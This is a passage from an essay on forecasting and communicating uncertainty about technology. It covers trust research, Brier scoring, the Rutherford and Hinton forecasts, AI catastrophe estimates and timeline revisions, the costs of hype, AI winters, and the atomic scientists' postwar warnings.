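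These numbers all described the present or the recent past. People might forgive uncertainty about the future more easily, or they might already doubt any forecast. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied 2,309 people in Britain during the first wave of COVID-19, telling some how many people were dying each day and others how many were expected to die each day in the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Giving even that wide range did not noticeably reduce trust in the forecast or its source. The vague statement again reduced trust in the number, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

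Kerr and colleagues also surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about a current figure, the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. The sample was large enough to show that adding a range slightly lowered trust in the number, by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. They never found that stating uncertainty raised trust, so being honest about a range loses little trust but brings no immediate gain.

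Other studies suggest that stating uncertainty can reduce some people's trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an American experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials from 2025 in which a margin of error combined with plain language made information seem less trustworthy in Norway. The drop in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes several studies of environmental risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

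*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens to trust when a forecast turns out badly. Participants received an announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, either as one confident figure or as a range with an explanation. They later learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less among those who had been told about the uncertainty at the start.

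Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, reviewed this research for public health officials and reached a similar view. They add that people react worse to disagreement among experts than to a margin of error. That matters for AI, where the public may hear one forecaster give an honest range and another give a range that doesn't overlap with it. Almost all of this evidence comes from health and official statistics, and none of the studies involved people forecasting the success of their own company.

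### Confident advisers, before and after the result

People prefer confident advisers, but advisers can be confident without claiming certainty. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants predicted an uncertain event after hearing advice, and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, most picked the one who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. The exception was a confident adviser who added "probably", which people disliked.

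Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested whether people act on such advice. In all but one of their studies, participants chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. So a technologist can confidently give an uncertain forecast, such as "I've studied this for ten years, and I'd put it at 30%."

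A confident adviser's reputation depends on what the audience finds out later. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), people ranked possible partners for a task. According to The Ladders' *Study reveals the trick to expressing confidence*, when candidates stated their confidence in writing, people ranked the confident ones highest, but ranked them below the cautious ones after learning that both had done badly.

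Other participants watched videos of candidates who showed confidence by speaking loudly and calmly and keeping eye contact. These candidates stayed popular even after people saw their poor scores. Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability, since speaking firmly leaves no claim that anybody can later quote. Candidates lost standing over their confident body language only when it was clearly tied to a claim that could be proved wrong.

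Ambitious speakers have a reason to sound certain and say little that can be checked. In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) describe a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to appear more certain than their rivals. Founders who compete for the same investors have a similar motive. Audiences can resist this false certainty by asking for a numerical forecast and recording it.

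### Scoring a forecaster

In 1950 Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score probability forecasts. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the gap between them, then average the squares over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

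Suppose two forecasters predict the same five advances, and two of the advances happen. The first forecaster gave each advance a 95% chance. Her penalty is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 for each advance that happened and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each that didn't. The total is 2.7125, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.54. The second forecaster gave each advance a 40% chance. His penalty is 0.36 for each advance that happened and 0.16 for each that didn't, for a total of 1.2 and a score of 0.24.

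The second forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events to which he gives a probability of 40% happen about 40% of the time. But he barely beats somebody who always says 50%, because he could not tell which advances would happen. A third forecaster who gave 80% to the two advances that happened and 20% to the others would score 0.04. Five forecasts are far too few to show whether someone is well calibrated; it takes dozens.

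Forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Exaggeration adds the first term, while the second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is unavoidable. If the first forecaster privately believed 40% and said 95% to sound impressive, her exaggeration added 0.55², or about 0.30, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

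A forecaster's score depends partly on which questions were chosen, and no scoring method can correct for that. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions, and by July 2026 it counted 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among those made from 2018 to 2024. It notes that it could have scored higher by predicting that nothing unusual would happen, which would have told readers nothing. The AI Forecast Ledger selects the most prominent predictions, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true.

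In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Ledger, whose record makes AI's promoters look foolish. He found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts and Todd himself had also underestimated it. Company leaders were generally too optimistic, but only slightly, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18.

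The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different decisions. In a ledger of hits and misses, a prediction that came true four months late is a miss, just like one that never came true. An investor who has to sell in December needs that kind of record, while a government deciding whether to prepare at all needs Todd's.

Forecasters can also misjudge what a measurement depends on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey in which the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might bring more scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they thought companies would publish as well as how skilled they thought the models would be.

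### Rutherford and Hinton

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence. The year before, two physicists in his Cambridge laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released much more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process as a whole used far more energy than it produced.

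Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and was annoyed. He soon thought of a different method. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If one neutron could set off a reaction that released two more, the process would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this until uranium fission was discovered in late 1938. In December 1942, a team in Chicago under Enrico Fermi ran the first reactor.

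Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong to rule out all the others. He would have been correct if he had included a date and said that nobody would get useful power from atoms by 1940. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. If so, he gave the public a more confident forecast than he gave the government.

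Hinton made the opposite error and expected too much too early. Many AI researchers have done the same, and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) traces such predictions back to 1958. Hinton's evidence about image recognition was also good, and American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology. But radiology survived, and the number of training places has grown. A 2013 study in Vancouver had already found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

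In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times by email that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together, which would make the radiologists more efficient and accurate.

Hinton deserves credit for answering for his forecast, which few forecasters do. His explanation that he meant only image analysis also fits what happened, because much of the error came from the gap between reading scans and being a radiologist. But it doesn't justify the advice to "stop training radiologists", which is about people and makes no sense as a claim about image analysis alone. And unless "wrong about the timing" comes with a new date, the forecast can never be proved wrong.

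Rutherford and Hinton each started from a sound result and extended it too far, Rutherford from one method to every possible method and Hinton from one task to a whole profession. Both knew their subject better than almost all of their listeners, which made a challenge unlikely. A listener could still have asked, "What would have to happen for you to be wrong?" That question might have led Rutherford to consider other particles and Hinton to consider the rest of a radiologist's work.

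### Putting a number on catastrophe

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in roughly the next ten years. His former colleague Jacob Coxon had just left the company over similar fears. Jones (2026) attacks both men in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug. Jones complains that they gave little detail and no evidence, that others then gave their own estimates of 10%, 20% or 30%, and that journalists repeated these round numbers without asking where they came from.

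Part of this complaint is right. A weather forecaster who says 10% can point to thousands of similar days, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI, so using the same figure for AI suggests a measurement that nobody made. A 10% forecast of extinction by 2036 also can't be scored in the usual way, because survival is the outcome it leads us to expect, and extinction would leave nobody to score it.

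The objection that the number is round is weaker. People round a number to show that it is approximate, and 11.3% would have been much worse. The estimate does lack a range, though. A researcher who thinks 10% is a fair summary but can't rule out 2% or 30% should give all three numbers.

Using words instead of numbers would not solve the problem. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reports the view of people in the industry that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". That wording fits almost any probability, as does the one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023. Hubinger gave a figure, so the public can see what he believes. Kent's analysts did not discover their disagreement until he made them give numbers.

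A speaker can also test a number for consistency. A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, and the speaker can ask whether that still seems right. The speaker can also split the forecast into steps. Somebody might give a 50% chance to AI that far exceeds human abilities within the decade, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. These invented figures multiply to 10%. A critic who thinks the second figure should be 4% can dispute that specific step, and the change would lower the total to 1%.

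A forecast should describe the event as carefully as the probability. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a survey about humans losing control of AI, which is a different event from everyone dying. Its "at least 10%" is also a minimum, not an estimate. A reader who remembers only "10%" from both reports will think the officials agree with Hubinger.

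The most useful part of Jones's article is his request for evidence. He says there is none for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A month later Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate supports one early step in the argument for catastrophe, but it provides little evidence about whether people would lose control of AI or what would happen if they did.

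A technologist who states such a probability should define the event, give a date and a range, and name the step that most affects the result. Forecasts about nearer events, such as test scores or the pace of research, would give the audience some record to judge the speaker by. Whether 10% is high enough to justify a public warning is a separate question.

### Revising a forecast in public

The AI Futures Project offers an unusually full record of forecasters changing their minds. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "intelligence explosion" from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". Others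 on the team expected it later still. A reader who saw only the title would have thought the group more confident in 2027 than it was.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with them, several AI 2027 authors moved their forecast dates later during 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to 75%.

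The grade depends on what goes into the average. A critic at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Progress was only 17% of what the group had predicted for how much AI speeds up AI companies' work, the measure closest to the story's central claim. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are fair, and they show why forecasters should choose their measures before the results come in and preferably let somebody else do the grading.

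In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI more useful to a company than all its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only a small change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but explained that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses".

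The largest revision came on November 10. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Everyone who wrote the November update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

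Their main reason was METR's estimate, from which they calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They said the model had been wrong, listed possible causes without settling on one, and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

The update has faults. Its title says the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", which omits both the forecast's probability and its condition about a slowdown. METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, so a large revision rests on one very uncertain figure. The update also calls for a pause in development in the same few paragraphs that present the forecast, so readers who reject the policy may dismiss the numbers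 too.

Other forecasters changed their predictions in the same weeks. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) covers several public revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. According to him, many people were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

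Forecasters who keep moving their dates can still be shown to be wrong. A Brier score can count every version of a forecast for as long as it stood, so a late change of mind does not erase earlier errors. The direction of the changes can also be tested. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should be unable to predict which way their next revision will go, because if they could, it would make sense to revise now. Someone who postpones the same event by a year every year fails this test. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

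Forecasters can prepare their audience for this. In an earlier experiment, Gretton and others found that changes in COVID-19 guidance hurt experts' credibility less if people had first read that change was to be expected as the science progressed. The April update opened by reminding readers of a similar warning: "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

In a good correction, the forecaster quotes the original forecast with its date, says what happened, and identifies which part was wrong: the event, the timing, the probability or the reasoning. The forecaster also gives a new forecast that people can check, and withdraws or defends any advice that depended on the old one. The correction should reach the people who heard the original, which usually means posting it in the same place with equal prominence.

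Hinton could have written: "In 2016 I said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that people should stop training them. Software now reads some scans very well, but hospitals need more radiologists than before. I mistook reading scans for the whole job, and I was wrong to advise against training radiologists." He could then have added what he expects by 2035 and how sure he is.

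## Bold promises: the arguments and the evidence

A forecaster who turns out to be wrong can publish a correction, but people who promise a technology have usually also raised money, hired staff and persuaded others to make plans, which a correction does not undo. Bold promises may still be worth making, because some technologies would never get built unless people believed in them before there was evidence that they worked.

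### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists have studied such promises since the 1990s, in a field called the sociology of expectations. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) describe their approach as looking at the future instead of into it, by asking how a promise affects people now, whether or not it later comes true. In their view, promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can demonstrate its value but investors have to keep paying.

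The central idea comes from Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, who argued that people convert promises into requirements. Moore's law, the best-known promise in computing, shows how:

1. Somebody makes a general promise. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade.
2. Other people turn it into a requirement. Chip makers planned new products on Moore's schedule, so their suppliers had to deliver better machines in time. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what each manufacturing step had to achieve, and by when.
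3. They measure progress against the requirement. A company that fell behind could expect to lose customers to one that had kept up.
4. They revise the promise, and the cycle starts again. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years.

Strangers could coordinate their work this way. A software company planning a release in four years could assume that chips would by then have four times as many components, and write a program that would run badly on existing chips. Its customers then needed the new chips, which gave chip makers a reason to build them. According to MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations*, the prediction and the industry's effort to keep up with it "seamlessly blended into one". Sociologists call such expectations performative, meaning they help bring about what they describe. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, by Borup, Brown and colleagues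 (2006), is the usual reference.

But Technology Review also calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception" and describes innovators as generally terrible at managing expectations. Moore had several years of data when he made his prediction, and each doubling paid for the next.

Political promises have had mixed results too. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a moon landing before the technology existed, and astronauts landed eight years later. In 1990 the first President Bush proclaimed the Decade of the Brain. Its goals included stopping or curing Alzheimer's disease, which nobody has yet done. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* compares the two and finds some value even in the Decade of the Brain, because the attention and money left neuroscientists better equipped. That is probably true, but supporters of any failed promise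 could say the same, so we can't use it to judge which promises were worth making.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a bolder defence in 1967. He thought that people often start ambitious projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then become inventive once they are committed, an idea he called the "hiding hand". Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein later tested it on about 2,000 projects and found that it held for roughly a fifth of them. In the rest, planners were too optimistic about benefits as well as costs. Most of the projects studied were infrastructure, and a research laboratory may have more room for invention than a railway does. Still, anyone who defends exaggeration by citing a famous success should also say how many projects that began with the same confidence failed.

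### In defence of hype and optimism

Tara Roberson, a social scientist who works with quantum physicists, thinks hype can start a useful argument. In *Can hype be a force for good?*, she describes hype as a way to "prototype" a future by showing people what it might be like while they can still object. She tested the idea on Mars exploration, quantum technology, and research programmes built around "grand challenges" facing society. In all three, promoters used hype to talk about competition, leadership and benefits to society. Only the grand-challenge programmes suggested a way for hype to invite the public to respond.

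So Roberson's evidence supports claims about what hype could do more than claims about what it usually does. She also acknowledges the damage hype can cause. In The Quantum Insider's *The Good, The Bad and The Inevitable*, she links exaggeration about stem cells to the growth of stem cell tourism, and says the trouble with hype usually comes from deception. She wants people who talk about quantum technology to be more open about risks and timelines. Her defence of hype depends on this openness, because people cannot argue with a promised future if they don't know when it is due, what it will cost or who will benefit.

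Nerlich (2012), in *Hype, honesty and trust*, uses the phrase "honest hype" for the emphasis that comes with telling any story. She takes the idea from Tim Radford, a science journalist who chose one finding a day from a hundred or so, and so told readers it mattered more than the others. "I select, therefore I hype," he wrote. Radford once called stem cells a magic tablecloth. He admitted the metaphor was lurid, but pointed out that nobody would get a headline out of an expensive laboratory technique of unproven merit.

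Honest hype is a good defence of choosing a subject and describing it vividly, but not of saying more than the evidence supports, which is what most critics mean by hype. Radford's tablecloth example shows how easily vivid description can lead to overstatement, since a reader could take "magic" as a comment on how well the treatment worked.

The philosopher John Danaher defends an attitude rather than a way of talking. He defines optimism as the view that good prevails over bad, and techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in this. *Techno-Optimism* gives the example of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, who said of climate change: "I'm sure we're going to do it." Danaher argues that to defend such a view, an optimist needs to establish certain facts, say what counts as good, show that good outweighs bad by that standard, and show that technology is responsible. Critics can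 challenge every step, for instance by arguing that growth cannot continue on a finite planet, or that people get used to each improvement and end up no happier.

Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible but that a modest version may be defensible. If a good future is possible and depends partly on what people do, then believing in it may lead them to work for it and so make it more likely. This gives engineers a reason to try something that will probably fail, but no reason to tell the public that it will probably succeed, because the argument requires only that success is possible. Bezos expressed certainty, which can have the opposite effect, because people who are sure that inventors will solve climate change have less reason to act themselves.

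### What bold promises cost

When a bold promise attracts research funding, that money can't be spent on other work. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union later funded the Human Brain Project, which he helped found and which ran from 2013 to 2023 at a cost of about €600 million. The project produced detailed brain atlases and useful computing tools, but no simulated human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter complaining that its approach was too narrow. Intemann counts the neglect of alternative approaches among the harms of hype, along with wasted investment and bad decisions about health.

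Patients can lose their health as well as their money. In 2015 a clinic in Florida injected what it described as stem cells into the eyes of three women with failing sight, and all three went largely or completely blind. At least one thought she was taking part in a clinical trial. The clinic was to blame, and no researcher had sent the women there, but years of confident talk about stem cells had helped to create the hope that the clinic exploited.

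Policymakers, too, may attend to the technology with the best story. In the 1980s, politicians and journalists talked constantly about industrial robots but said little about programmable logic controllers, the simple devices that run factory machines in sequence, though these arguably changed factories more. Joly and Le Renard (2021) observe that a technological promise can make one technology look necessary. This helps its supporters coordinate and makes it harder for others to propose alternatives.

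The most commonly mentioned harm of hype, a loss of public trust in science, has the weakest evidence. Master and Resnik (2013), in *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, noted that many scholars believed hype reduces trust by raising expectations that scientists then fail to meet. They found little research on whether this happens and called for more. The US Office of Research Integrity nevertheless cites them in its teaching material for the statement that "we face a real risk of further erosion in the public's trust". The worry is reasonable, but readers could easily mistake the citation for evidence.

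The evidence since then is mixed. In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, trust fell further when a confident announcement proved wrong than when an uncertain one did. But the experiment measured trust in one government representative, shortly after one disappointment. Most of the British public trust university scientists, even after decades of promised breakthroughs. A proper test would need to give some people exaggerated promises and others measured ones, wait until the promises failed, check that people had noticed, and then ask how much they trusted science as well as the speaker. As Nerlich points out, the result would also depend on how the researchers defined hype, the public and trust.

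There is better evidence that a field can lose the confidence of its funders. Brown and Michael say that failed expectations in medical biotechnology severely damaged the credibility of professions and companies. They studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients. Its early promoters presented animals as a convenient supply of spare parts, but researchers then ran into organ rejection and the danger of spreading animal diseases to people. Surgeons eventually transplanted a genetically modified pig's heart into a patient in January 2022, and he lived for two months.

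### Physicists who dislike hype and use it

In *Hype in science communication*, Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre (2025) asked 24 quantum physicists in five online focus groups why scientists take part in hype if they can see these harms. Twenty-two of the physicists were men, and all 24 worked at one international research centre in the United Arab Emirates.

The physicists mostly blamed other people for the hype. They saw large technology companies as driving it, and complained about journalists and about social media that reward simple, enthusiastic stories. According to a conference abstract, *Scientist views on Science Communication hype* (Soto-Sanfiel, 2024), they were particularly angry at the marketing departments of research institutions. Others were more frustrated with a funding system that made them promote their work.

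They also admitted to using hype themselves. They needed grants, which required papers in prestigious journals. *Selling science*, an article from the National University of Singapore, reports that some said it was difficult to build a career without joining the "hype train". They excused themselves by saying that the academic system forced them into it and that their own contribution was small. Soto-Sanfiel calls this cognitive dissonance, because the same people thought hype was bad for scientific integrity.

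Their complaint about marketing departments is only partly fair. Sumner and colleagues found a lot of exaggeration in university press releases, but scientists often see a release before it goes out and could object. Exaggeration can also start in the papers. *The Quantum Hype in the Scientific Sphere* (Karami and Cramer, 2026) examines what peer-reviewed articles promise about quantum technology and connects hype with the spread of the media's methods into science.

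The NUS article happens to support the physicists' case against their press offices. It says the study was "published in Nature", one of the most prestigious journals in science, but the reference at the bottom of the page lists Humanities and Social Sciences Communications, a different journal from the same publisher.

The focus groups cannot show how common any of this is. Participants recruited one another, so they may already have shared opinions, and people tend to choose flattering reasons when explaining their own behaviour. The participants' reason is still plausible, and a simple game shows why.

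### A game between two laboratories

Two laboratories compete for the same funders, and each decides whether to describe its work in a measured way or hype it. The numbers are invented and stand for the money and attention each laboratory receives.

| | B is measured | B hypes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is measured** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A hypes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

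If B makes measured claims, A gets 4 by hyping and 3 by being measured. If B hypes, A gets 2 by hyping and 1 by being measured. A does better by hyping in either case, and so does B, so both hype and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were measured. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A laboratory director who understands this still can't fix it alone, because a measured laboratory next to one that hypes gets the worst result in the table. A shared rule that penalizes hype can fix it. Hyping always brings exactly 1 extra point, so any penalty larger than 1 makes the measured choice better. If a funder takes away 2 points for exaggeration, hyping alone brings 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for staying measured. The funder could apply the penalty by comparing each new application with what the applicant promised last time.

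The laboratories may also stay measured without a funder if they expect to meet again. Suppose each stays measured until the other hypes, and then hypes from then on. Let *d* be the probability of another round after each one. Staying measured is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Hyping now is worth 4 in this round and 2 in every later one, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Staying measured is therefore worth at least as much when *d* is 1/2 or more. An established university department probably meets that condition, but a start-up that will run out of money in six months does not. In a field with hundreds of competitors, it is also hard to notice who broke the agreement.

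The game supports the physicists' claim that the system puts pressure on them, but not their claim that their own part is small, because each laboratory that starts to hype takes 2 points from a competitor that makes measured claims.

It also assumes that hype brings no new money into the field. If it did, two laboratories that both hyped might get 5 each, and hype would benefit them jointly as well as individually. The sociology of expectations would predict roughly this in a young field. But the table leaves out patients and taxpayers, so an outcome that benefits both laboratories may still be bad overall.

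### Early promises about AI

Many researchers believe that hype eventually hurts the whole field, because disappointed funders withdraw their money. The standard example is AI. According to ICAEW's *The history of AI winters*, the projects of the 1960s fell far short of what their designers had proposed, official reports were negative, and governments around the world cut funding. Researchers call a period of such cuts an AI winter.

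Early AI attracted plenty of hype. In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After 50 attempts, a computer running it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the same year Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published predictions that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued.

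None of this had happened by 1973, when James Lighthill reported on AI to the British body that funded science. He wrote that no part of the field had yet produced "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. Britain then concentrated its support on a few universities. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics, and AI researchers complained that he had misunderstood their subject.

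In Britain, then, broken promises seem to have contributed to the cuts. Elsewhere their role is less clear. In 1969 the US Congress told the Defense Department, the largest funder of American AI, to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. This affected many sciences, whether or not their researchers had made extravagant promises. Neural networks lost support around 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not perform some basic tasks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran has argued that later accounts exaggerate the proof's effect. The historian Thomas Haigh denies that there was a first AI winter, since the number of people working in AI grew during the 1970s.

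The next warning came from Drew McDermott, the AI researcher who had criticised "wishful mnemonics". At a conference in 1984, he described the unease of researchers who thought expectations had risen too high. He imagined start-ups failing, the government withdrawing its money, and everyone hurriedly renaming their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people were calling this the "AI winter".

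Much of it came true within a few years. Customers found that expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, were expensive to keep up to date. The market for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI, began to collapse in 1987. But cheaper general-purpose workstations had caught up with these machines and would have ruined that business even if nobody had exaggerated.

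Hype probably made AI funding easier to cut when money was short or a cheaper alternative appeared. The history does not show that hype was enough to cause a collapse, and two disputed AI winters are too few to establish a general rule.

### Promises about AI in 2025 and 2026

Talk of an AI winter returned in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* attributes it partly to an MIT study claiming that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return on their AI investment, and partly to disappointment with GPT-5. The Bank of England warned about a bubble, as did Sam Altman while he was raising money for OpenAI. *AI winter and AI bubble* (Nerlich, 2025) reports that careful observers asked whether people meant a bubble in AI technology or in AI markets.

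The question was a good one, because shares can crash while a technology improves, as internet shares did in 2000. If the technology had entered a winter, progress would have stalled. Instead, an AI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture the following May, though that result doesn't show whether investors have paid too much.

AI executives have made promises about medicine as large as any from 1958. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis told the American television programme 60 Minutes that the end of disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He also said AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written in an October 2024 essay that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Headlines often dropped his condition that the five to ten years would begin only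 once there was AI far more powerful than any that existed then.

Scientists who develop drugs object to such promises. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes a blog for the journal Science, has argued for years that designing molecules is not the main obstacle. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they prove unsafe or because researchers chose the wrong biological target. If AI cut the time to design a drug from five years to one month, and testing and approval took seven years, patients would still wait just over seven years. Most candidates would still fail unless AI also improved the choice of target.

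Hassabis could have said, "We may soon design drugs in months instead of years. Testing them in people will still take years, and I don't know how many more will succeed." This claim would still be exciting, and it would not lead someone with a serious illness to expect a cure by a particular date.

Defenders of the executives reply that people have often dismissed claims as hype that later came true, and they have some strong examples. The Navy's announcement in 1958 also predicted machines that would recognise people and instantly translate speech into another language, and an ordinary phone now does both. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years later than Simon and Newell had predicted. Software settled an open problem in algebra in 1996, and AI has since proved much more important theorems. Todd compared recent forecasts with events and found that company leaders had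 been only slightly too optimistic.

These successes are a good reason not to dismiss a promise merely because it sounds extravagant, but they don't show that the speakers were justified at the time. Rosenblatt's machine could tell left from right, which was almost no evidence that its successors would translate speech. A funder who relied on Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess would have waited three decades past the deadline for it to come true.

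In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but he did not specify whose code. Many programmers thought this absurd, and it did not happen that quickly across the software industry as a whole. In October he said it was already true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. A programmer deciding in March whether to change careers needed to know whether he meant the whole industry or only some companies.

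## Bold warnings: the arguments and the evidence

Technologists who warn about a technology have much the same problem as those who promote it, because both want people to act before the evidence is complete. People may ignore a mild warning, but a dramatic one may mislead them, or make them trust the technologists less if nothing happens.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that had built the bomb, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. In December, a group in Chicago started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The scientists told the public that other countries could soon build the bomb too, that no defence against it existed, and that only international control could prevent an arms race.

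Many of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb set out to frighten people. In January 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey published an article in *Collier's* titled "I'm a Frightened Man", in which he told readers, "I write this to frighten you." The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected Hiroshima after the attack, described a similar bomb falling on Manhattan and killing about 300,000 people in *One World or None*, a popular book of essays from the same year. In June 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight.

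The scientists appealed to fear because they doubted that anything milder would persuade governments to give up some control over their own weapons. Albert Einstein told The Atlantic in 1945 that the bomb might "intimidate the human race into bringing order into its international affairs", which he thought people would not do otherwise. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later said its purpose was to preserve civilisation "by scaring men into rationality".

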